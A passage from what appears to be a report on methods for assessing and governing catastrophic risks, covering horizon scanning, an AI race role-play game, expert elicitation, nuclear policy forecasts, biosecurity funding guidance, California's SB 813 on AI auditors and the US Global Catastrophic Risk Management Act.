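Scanning is one of the few methods here whose track record someone has checked. About a decade after the 2009 scan, Sutherland and colleagues reviewed its 15 issues. They judged that five had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six had developed moderately, three hadn't emerged, and one had had little effect. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% hadn't heard of the microplastics issue. These results are encouraging, but Wintle and colleagues note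 that researchers still need to look for issues the scans missed. Identifying five important issues would be much less impressive if the scan had overlooked twenty others.

No one has tested how often scans change decisions either, although there are individual cases. An Australian system that searches the web for signs of animal and plant disease picked up a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm. The farm had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France, and other bankrupt farms were selling theirs abroad. Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The scan worked because it led to a specific object that customs officers could clean. Scans for existential hazards will rarely lead to something so easy to act on, though Wintle and others have used a similar method to identify emerging issues in biological engineering.

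### Playing it out

A horizon scan can alert a government to a new technology but tells it little about how its rivals will react. Role-play exercises can help explore those reactions. They suit situations in which several parties with conflicting aims respond to each other, nobody has a full list of the options, and large changes are likely. Green, Graefe and Armstrong tested the method on real conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they tried to predict decisions by imagining themselves in the positions of the people involved. When people acted out the roles and interacted with one another, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often.

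In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a game about AI development that they had tried at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. In the early versions, players chose their own roles and could attempt nearly anything. In each turn, which stood for one or two years, players negotiated and then took secret and public actions, and a facilitator announced what had happened to the world. Players were told to be realistic without being too cautious, so about one action in ten should be something they thought only 10% likely. Afterwards the facilitator revealed the secrets, and the players said which results they had found implausible.

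In a later version, eight players act as the leaders and defence chiefs of the United States and China and as the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. They divide a limited supply of skilled researchers between projects, and dice rolls determine which projects succeed.

The game became *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An elicitation specialist asked the three lead facilitators what patterns they remembered. They recalled that technology firms often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own country, and the side losing the race sometimes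 used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but they seldom did so until governments stepped in, and even then players often cheated on their agreements.

The fact that players raced is weak evidence that governments will. The game's designers set out to explore a race, and they made skilled researchers scarce partly to create tension between the players. The facilitators helped design the game and decided many of its outcomes, and the findings come from their recollections. They write that running the games has made them much more worried about a war over AI. They may be right to worry more, or they may be affected by having watched the same simulated war many times.

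A more modest use of such games is to look for ways a plan could fail. If players sign an agreement to slow AI development and one of them finds a way around it within an hour, the drafters of a real agreement should check whether a government could do the same. The discovery is useful even if it happened in only one of 43 games, because the game doesn't have to predict what will happen.

### Asking experts for a number

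When funders or ministers ask how likely a catastrophe is, the answer usually comes from somebody's judgement. Of the sources that Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to particular data, models or arguments.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect such judgements. Experts give numbers because people can interpret the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as good odds. In a 2018 survey, respondents' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%.

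The best-known procedure is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the questions separately and give reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary. People with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone may then revise their answers. A newer protocol called IDEA lets participants argue openly and doesn't push them to agree. They give their final estimates in private, and the organisers combine them.

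What experts say about unprecedented events depends heavily on who interviews them. Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Several denied that it could happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what such a disease would have to be like. After that, all but one gave useful and fairly consistent answers. The exception thought that public health services would always be able to stop such a disease, a claim that others can examine. None of the specialists would let him quote them, because they feared for their reputations. Manheim learned things this way that a postal survey would have missed, but an interviewer who presses this hard may also lead people towards the answer he expects.

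Experts on a hazard can be poor judges of probability, so researchers often also consult superforecasters, people who did very well in large forecasting tournaments. Their record is strongest on questions that resolve within about a year, a much shorter period than most existential risks require. Even over a single month, good forecasters can disagree widely about an event with no precedent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives an example from March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest.

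A group's average answer can be better than most of its members' answers, because individual errors partly cancel out. Errors don't cancel when everyone has read the same papers or filled in the survey at the same conference. Discussion can also cause problems, because people may go along with a confident colleague or split into hostile camps.

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, then compared ten ways of estimating the probability of an existential hazard. They informally rated each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are to policymakers and the public.

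| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
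| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar methods | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Philosophical arguments include the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from our place in the sequence of all human lives. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. A drawback of a market on human extinction is that nobody could collect their winnings if extinction happened.

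The methods that are easiest for a small group to use are among the weakest on everything else, which probably helps explain why so many confident guesses circulate. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that no method was best overall. They recommended choosing a method to fit the purpose and using Delphi-style elicitation much more. Their sharpest criticism was of how people use the methods. Authors often failed to explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, even where this would have taken little effort, and others kept citing poor estimates when better ones existed. Beard and his colleagues attributed this mainly to concern for reputation, since authors who admit uncertainty look less credible.

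### Pooling five answers

Someone has to combine the experts' estimates into one number, and the choice of method can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose five experts put the chance of a certain catastrophe this century at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%.

The median, or middle answer, is 2%, and the mean is 5.7%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Dividing each probability *p* by 1 − *p* gives the odds, so 20% becomes 0.25. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is about 0.0267. Dividing that by 1.0267 turns it back into a probability, about 2.6%.

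A measure that halved the risk would reduce it by 2.85 percentage points based on the experts' mean estimate, but by only 1 point based on their median. A ministry comparing costs and benefits could easily approve the measure using the mean and reject it using the median, even though both come from the same expert estimates.

Unusual answers affect the three methods differently. If the most worried expert says 40% instead of 20%, the mean rises to 9.7% and the geometric mean of odds to about 3.1%, while the median does not change. If the least worried expert says 0.0005% instead of 0.5%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.7%. If any expert says zero, the geometric mean of odds falls to zero, however high the other answers are.

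The best pooling method depends on why the experts disagree. The expert at 20% may know about a weakness that the others have overlooked, in which case using the median would discard the most important answer. Or she may have misread the question, in which case most of the mean would come from one mistake. The organiser can often find out by asking her, which is the main reason to collect explanations as well as numbers. When that isn't possible, it seems best to publish all five answers and show whether the decision changes with the pooling method.

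Combining medians causes a further problem. An organiser might multiply the group's median for the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI by its median for the chance that such an AI would cause extinction. The result can differ a good deal from the median the same people would give if asked directly about extinction from AI.

### Asking what a measure would change

Most elicitations estimate only the size of the risk, which is little help to an official choosing between measures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophe both as things stood and if governments adopted particular policies. They did this work for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network.

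They recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts needed at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. All but three of the 151 participants completed a second survey, about policies, in the summer of 2024. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. The main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

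Participants then considered six policies and estimated, for each one, the risk of catastrophe if it were in force and the chance that governments would act to implement it within about three years. They were asked to count only what the policy itself would cause. For example, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia would also be a sign that the two countries were getting on better, but participants were to count only any reduction in risk that came from limiting weapons.

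| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of the risk of accidental or inadvertent use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint rules and a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
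| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

These figures are medians, and individual answers varied widely. The middle half of the experts expected the six policies together to reduce the risk by 31% to 80%, and a few expected them to increase it. Ending the president's sole authority was the most divisive single policy, with 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters expecting it to make a catastrophe more likely, mainly because it might slow a response or weaken deterrence. Some measures that people have argued over for decades, including an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, did not change the median forecast.

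Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about which policies would help most. Both groups ranked the communications network first, but the median expert thought it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster by 0.1. This difference matters much more to a foundation choosing between nuclear risk and pandemics than to one that has already decided to spend its money on nuclear risk.

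Judging by their estimates for all six policies together, participants seem to have found the instruction about causes hard to follow. If each policy cut the risk independently, the experts' separate medians would combine to a cut of about 65%. They estimated 50%, which makes sense if the policies' effects partly overlap. The superforecasters' separate medians would combine to about 36%, yet they estimated 42%. Medians don't multiply exactly, so this difference may mean nothing. But some participants may have pictured a world in which nuclear-armed rivals had agreed to all six policies, and credited the policies with reductions in risk that came from friendlier relations.

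Nobody will be able to check the answers directly, because whether or not governments build the network, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Williams and colleagues tried an indirect test called reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the median expert will say. Limited evidence suggests that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting real events, but this may not hold for questions about 2045. In any case, participants' scores were not significantly related to their views on how well the policies would work.

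The survey was in English and had very few participants from eastern Europe or East Asia, so it barely captured Russian, Chinese and Korean views, even though the study was about what Russia, China and North Korea might do. Relatively few participants had worked in government. Williams and colleagues concede that the list of policies leaned towards restraint. They also warn against using the results to calculate cost-effectiveness, partly because the survey didn't distinguish a war that kills 10 million people from one that kills billions.

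Other forecasting projects have used narrower questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus judge whether confidence-building measures between states are likely to succeed. The Carnegie Endowment study is about whether particular crises would turn nuclear, rather than the chance of nuclear use anywhere over many years. People are less likely to imagine different scenarios when the question is about a single crisis or measure, but their answers are less informative about the total risk.

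The reasons that participants gave Williams and colleagues may be more useful than their numerical forecasts. Supporters of the communications network often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as proof that leaders need to reach each other quickly. Doubters replied that some states had failed to use the hotlines they already had, or might use a new one to spread false information. That dispute is partly about past events, so a historian who found out which calls went unanswered, and why, would give the designers of a new network firmer evidence than another round of forecasts would.

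## Turning a finding into a proposal that can be adopted

Suppose the lawyer in the grain example finds that one of the two supplier governments can stop exports by decree. The ministry's officials had told her that such a finding would persuade them to pay for a larger reserve. She still has nothing that the government could adopt, because her finding describes another country's export law and doesn't include a proposal to buy grain.

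### From a finding to a request

She has to find out who can approve the proposal. In this invented country, the agriculture ministry runs the reserve and a regulation fixes its size. The cabinet can amend the regulation without parliament, but the finance ministry has to release the money. Briefing members of parliament would therefore mostly be a waste of effort.

The researcher then needs to make an exact request. A minister could agree to "strengthen food security" without buying any wheat. A request to raise the emergency reserve from three months' supply to six by the end of next year is harder to accept and then ignore.

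The wording of the regulation matters as much as the request. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke warned about subtle loopholes, and a rule on grain reserves could have many. If the ministry must "hold" six months' supply, it might count wheat that belongs to private millers, who could sell it at any time. If "supply" includes animal feed, the ministry could fill the warehouses with barley that few people would want to eat. A clause that lets the minister release grain "to stabilise prices" would let him empty the reserve in an election year, before any volcano had erupted. One way to find such gaps is to give the draft to a finance official who would rather not pay, and ask for the cheapest way to comply.

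Somebody also has to bear the cost. Grain spoils, so the ministry would have to sell old stock and buy new every year. Taxpayers would cover the losses, and farmers might complain that the sales pushed down prices at harvest time. Farmers will find out about the proposal eventually, so it is better to consult them while the draft can still change. Selling the old grain abroad might satisfy them, for example.

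The lawyer's last decisions are when to submit the proposal and who should present it, although she should think about both early. If the cabinet settles the March budget in November, a proposal submitted in February will have to wait for the next year's budget, however good it is. She may also be the wrong person to present it. The finance minister might treat a proposal from the farmers' union as a request for a subsidy, but take the same proposal more seriously from the national security adviser. Clarke counts getting a group of people to endorse a policy as part of the work, and that can take longer than the drafting.

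He also cautions that a policy can do harm by limiting later policies. For AI, he thought most effort should go into general measures useful in many futures, along with specific ideas that are obviously good. A larger grain reserve is general in this sense, since it would help after an eruption, a war or an export ban.

### Involving officials from the start

The lawyer benefited from talking to the officials before she started. Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes recommend this to researchers generally in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide they wrote for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They list "Policy engagement happens after you publish research" among common misconceptions, and prefer researchers and officials to design, carry out and deliver the work together.

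One of their six case studies concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The researchers identified a weakness in the negotiations, then worked with a specialist in the process to learn what the treaty's members could realistically achieve. They talked to the people involved to build trust and hear what they expected. They held a workshop only after these conversations, and each participant spoke for five minutes on the understanding that nobody would be quoted by name. They wrote different versions of the results for different readers and submitted the report to the convention.

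In another case, CSER researchers helped international organisations set up systems for spotting future threats. They designed each system in workshops with the organisation's staff, coached them through its first use, and shared authorship of a publication so that the organisation had a stake in it. By contrast, experts who address the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, are advised to bring a script and not improvise.

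Rios Rojas and colleagues put less weight than Clarke on researchers' knowledge of government. They think understanding how policy gets made is desirable but not essential, because officials want the expert's knowledge of the subject and usually manage the process themselves. That is probably true when a committee has asked for evidence, but less so when nobody in government has asked for anything, which is common with extreme risks. Their guide's own steps for creating a bill require knowledge of parliamentary procedure, a database of sympathetic politicians and help with campaigning. The steps end when the draft comes before Parliament, well before it could become law.

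The case studies are based on interviews with six CSER researchers and one science-policy broker about engagements that the guide calls successful. There are no failures to compare them with, so it is hard to tell which steps contributed to their success. The steps also omit a risk of working closely with officials. A researcher who asks early what is realistic may end up proposing only what a department was already willing to do, which may be far too little for an extreme risk.

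### A proposal in the form of a procedure

Some proposals are easy to adopt because they specify who should do what, and when. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, led the drafting of one example, *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, for funders deciding whether to pay for life-science research. Contributors included Marc Lipsitch, who had estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza.

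The three-step procedure starts after a funder has shortlisted applications on scientific merit, so nobody spends time assessing the safety of projects it would have rejected anyway.

1. **Rapid screening.** The funder first asks whether the research takes place entirely on computers. If so, it goes to a separate review. If not, the funder asks whether the project involves a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic, a change to a biological agent that could make it more harmful on a large scale, or an agent whose danger to people is unknown. If all three answers are no, the ordinary safety checks are enough.
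2. **Detailed assessment.** If any answer is yes, the funder considers how bad an accident or deliberate misuse could be and how likely it is, given the methods, the laboratory, its safety staff and its record. It then weighs the risk against the benefit and asks whether safer research could achieve the same thing.
3. **Risk mitigation.** If the funder still wants to go ahead, it checks the laboratory's standards, its security plan, its plan for handling sensitive results before publication, and its plan to pause and notify the funder if something alarming turns up. Where these are weak, the funder can pay to improve them or turn the project down.

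NTI sets four conditions for work on agents that could cause widespread harm to people. Researchers must show that they will work safely, that they have minimised the remaining risk, that substantial public health benefits are likely soon and will be shared fairly, and that no safer research would achieve the same goals.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether microbes around wheat roots help the plant grow in cool, dim light. It plans to collect soil from ten farms, grow whatever microbes it finds, and add them to potted wheat. The project isn't purely computational, doesn't use a known epidemic pathogen, and won't modify any organisms. But the team can't say what is in the soil, so a cautious grants officer answers yes to the question about unknown agents.

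In the detailed assessment she asks about the laboratory and its methods, and whether anything in the samples is likely to spread between people. She also asks whether the team could learn the same thing more safely. The team replies that it could buy a dozen well-studied root microbes from a public collection. The project then no longer contains anything unknown, so it passes the rapid screening and goes ahead with ordinary safety checks. If the team had needed the farm soil, she would have moved to the third step and asked, among other things, whether a qualified biosafety officer had approved the plan.

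The example also shows where the procedure is vague. Almost any handful of soil contains microbes that nobody has studied, and a less cautious officer might have answered no and avoided a month's delay. The decision about benefits also depends on judgement, so two funders could reach opposite conclusions about the same application. NTI is still working on its guidance for purely computational research, and a separate framework for biological design with AI is also to come. Until then, funders must use other guidelines for this fast-growing work. The guidance is not binding, and a team that one funder refuses can apply to another.

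### Whether officials use evidence

Most advice about influencing policy comes from people describing their own successes. Two studies of local government offer better evidence, although neither is about catastrophes.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued large studies more than small ones, but on average didn't mind whether a study came from a rich country or a poor one. In another, the researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session about reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap measure with good evidence behind it. Informing mayors this way raised the probability that their municipality sent such letters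 by 10 percentage points, from a base of roughly 30%.

So a talk can change what a government does, though it did not lead most of the mayors who heard the evidence to adopt the policy. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to things such as letters and forms. These cities should have been easier to convince, because they had produced the evidence themselves, but they adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

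The best predictor of which changes a city kept was whether the trial had altered an existing communication or created a new one. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing communications and 12% of the new ones. The strength of the result did little to predict adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is the main reason for the gap. If a city already posts a monthly water bill, the improved version goes out next month without anyone making a decision, while a new letter needs a budget and someone to send it. The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use existing communications, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

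The adoption rates are probably higher than a researcher on extreme risks should expect. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one alone, and it brings in money within months. A grain reserve for a volcanic winter needs several ministries, costs money every year and may show no benefit in anyone's lifetime. No one can run a trial of it. But a disaster elsewhere can make ministers want a plan immediately, and neither study covers that situation.

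The finding about inertia seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns how offices work rather than what they work on. It favours enlarging an existing reserve over founding a new agency for food catastrophes. It also favours adding screening questions to a form that grant officers already fill in.

### From regulatory markets to a California law

A proposal for regulating AI shows how much can change between a paper and a statute. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) built on a model that Hadfield had introduced for regulating a global economy, and that the two first applied to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark worked on policy at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic.

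Hadfield and Clark thought governments faced two problems. Legislators can require an AI system to be fair or safe, but they lack the technical knowledge to say what that means for an engineer. If they leave the details to industry bodies, people whom voters can't remove end up making political choices. Under their scheme, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the sector must hire one of these regulators, which can set requirements, monitor the company and fine it. The government audits the results.

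For self-driving cars, say, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator might demand data from the vehicles and use machine learning to find dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash. The government would check whether the cars under that regulator stayed within the limit, and could take away its licence if they didn't. Companies could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but in principle they couldn't shop for a laxer one, because every regulator would have to deliver the same outcome.

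Hadfield and Clark describe how their scheme could fail. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they can't support a competitive market of regulators. A private regulator might also help its customers cheat. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Underfunded oversight by the US aviation authority preceded the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Hadfield and Clark think their scheme would fail in the same way if a government didn't pay for proper supervision.

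The people involved have described how the idea reached California. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored the bill, SB 813. In *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that much of the heart of the idea came from Hadfield. She said that it grew out of her earlier work on why law and regulation were failing to keep up with technology and globalisation, and that she and Clark later proposed it for AI safety. Freedman also credited Dean Ball, a policy writer who had argued for a version called private governance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of its largest inspirations. It is therefore clear where the general idea came from, but not where particular clauses in the final law originated.

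Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025. Compulsion was dropped early, and in the version discussed on the podcast, companies could volunteer for certification and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, among those who endorsed an early version. The Senate passed a later version by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026 (FastDemocracy, *SB 813*, 2026).

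The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill for a July hearing. By then the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standard. The lower level covered compliance with state law. The higher level was for systems that went well beyond it, and specially qualified auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would assess those systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the IVOs but drops the commission and the two levels. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

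| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Bill before the July hearing | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Government sets outcomes that companies must meet | Commission writes minimum and advanced standards | No required outcome; a state agency sets criteria for IVOs |
| Must a company take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Role of the private body | Sets requirements, monitors, can fine | Assesses systems against the advanced standards | Assesses risks, with methods it proposes in its application |
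| Check on the private body | Government measures outcomes and can revoke its licence | Commission sets criteria for IVOs and rules for suspending auditors | Agency sets criteria and suspension rules; IVOs report annually |

The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what they must show, and when they should lose the title. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The protection from lawsuits has shrunk too. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

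At the July hearing, the bill's supporters included Fathom, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, several groups that campaign on AI safety or children's welfare, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Most of the organised opposition came from business. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the commission had to follow the usual procedure for making regulations. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that California would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules.

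The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took some of this criticism seriously and suggested more staff or specialist working groups. McNerney accepted amendments requiring the commission to follow existing auditing standards where it could and avoid duplicate work. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, answered the more general complaint by arguing that a standing body could update standards that would go out of date if written into statute. The final bill kept the working groups and the instructions about existing standards but dropped the commission. Neither the committee's analysis nor the announcement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, explains why, so they don't establish that the Chamber's opposition was the reason.

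Other critics think the approach is too soft. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. An assessor that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. Fathom replies in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that its model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate.

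The reply fits Hadfield and Clark's scheme better than it fits the law. In their scheme, a lenient regulator would lose its licence if its customers' products did too much harm. The California law sets no required outcome, and IVOs propose their own metrics. The ban on payment by results stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but the company can still choose an assessor with a reputation for leniency. The agency could largely fix this by writing demanding criteria. Lenient audits may also do limited damage while audits are voluntary and courts are free to discount them.

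The law can also be seen more favourably. Several earlier California AI bills would have required independent audits, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact. Business groups had objected to one proposal partly because the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", without agreed standards or rules of conduct. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to create that profession. If it turns out to be competent, a later legislature could require companies to use it without facing the same objection. Hadfield seems content with a voluntary start. In a statement published by Fathom, she praised a Connecticut measure that lets companies opt in.

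Politicians elsewhere have already gone back to making outside checks mandatory. In the spring of 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors every year. In June a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft federal bill that would require large developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to check on them twice a year.

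## Putting a measure into practice

If the cabinet in the grain example approves the larger reserve in its November budget, the country will still have only three months' grain. Someone at the agriculture ministry must be responsible for doubling it by the end of next year. She needs money to buy and replace the wheat, and staff who know how to keep it dry and free of weevils. She also needs a rule about when to open the warehouses, because a great eruption would cool the fields months before any shop ran short, and a minister who waited for empty shelves would start rationing too late. The ministry should rehearse the distribution to find problems such as a missing contract for lorries. Someone then has to fix those problems and check a year later that they haven't returned.

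An adopted measure still needs an owner, a budget, staff, a trigger for action, rehearsal and review. It can fail at any of these points while remaining official policy, and the failure is easy to miss when the disaster may not happen for centuries.

### The American law of 2022

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a much larger defence bill. The act requires the government to study the risks and plan how to keep people alive if prevention fails. The U.S. Code gives most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, together with the administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

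| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophic and existential risk and report to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add an annex to each of the federal interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe | None |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after the annex |
| Recommend further action and any new powers to Congress | None |
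| Report to Congress on the strategy and the lessons of the exercise | One year after the exercise |

The deadlines for the exercise and the final report both depend on an annex that has no deadline, so nothing that follows the annex can be late until someone writes it.

The strategy's drafters must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, perhaps including power and water, and that state and local governments are largely out of action or as badly hit as everyone else. They must also assume that the armed forces are fighting a war or are otherwise unable to help much.

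An earlier version of the bill assigned responsibility more clearly. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, it would have set up an interagency committee to assess the risks and write the response strategy. The enacted law has no such committee. Instead, the Secretary coordinates with officials from a long list of agencies, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the National Science Foundation. One listed agency, the US Agency for International Development, closed in 2025. The law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and the sections that create the duties provide no money for them. A committee might also have been slow, but assessing the risks and planning the response would have been its only job.

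Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for the department. It came out around the end of October 2024 (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), about ten months after the legal deadline. The report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examines six hazards. It covers "emerging technologies", the last item on the law's list, by studying AI and by including synthetic biology under pandemics.

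| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroid or comet | An object about 3 km across hits roughly every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Steady or falling |
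| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Appears to be rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points | Appears to be rising |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will become more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases | Appears to be rising |
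| Supervolcano | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, weak on when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably continue to. They thought the main influences were the speed and kind of technological change, how well countries coordinate, whether human development stalls badly enough to destabilise societies, and how the hazards affect each other.

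Congress had asked for an estimate of all the risks combined over the next 30 years. The calculation is simple for supervolcanoes, where a yearly probability of 6.7 in 100,000 comes to about 0.2%, or 1 in 500, over 30 years. It isn't feasible for nuclear war, because the published estimates include almost every possible answer. Willis and colleagues gave separate estimates where they thought this feasible, but their summary of findings has no combined figure. They headed one part of their explanation "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Leaving out a combined figure is scientifically defensible, but it gave the department less than the law had specified.

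They also listed measures against each hazard. For supervolcanoes, they included untested ideas for limiting an eruption's effects, such as catching the erupted material in stratospheric tents. For AI, they left the row on response and recovery empty because they thought nobody knew enough about what a disaster would look like. They advised governments to make plans when the evidence about a risk is adequate, and to adapt planning where the uncertainty can't be resolved.

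The first part of that advice is a weak reason to delay the strategy, though a department could cite it. The law sets no such condition for the strategy, and officials can plan to supply food, water and medicine without knowing which hazard will strike, because people need them after almost any catastrophe.

By October 2026 neither the annex nor an exercise to test it seems to have become public. The annex may still exist, because FEMA keeps some interagency plans off public systems for security reasons. The agency has continued to add other annexes. FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) describes how the federal government would help with a mass evacuation, on the principle that evacuation is a state and local responsibility. A strategy under the 2022 law, by contrast, would have to cover situations where state and local governments can barely function.

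The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* lists national exercises for a hurricane in 2018, a cyber emergency in 2020 and an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest in 2022. FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because it was busy with Covid-19. Another began in April 2026, but it would satisfy the law only if it tested the missing strategy. A hurricane or an earthquake is also an easier test than the one Congress described, because most of the country could still send help.

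Accounts conflict about what happens to the lessons from exercises. Legis1, reporting on an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, writes that the government has no formal system for tracking them across exercises. The Congressional Research Service (2024) had earlier reported that Homeland Security accepted criticism on this point and created two programmes to rank after-action reports and set deadlines for them. The programmes may have lapsed, or they may never have covered exercises run by other agencies. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that someone is following up on the lessons.

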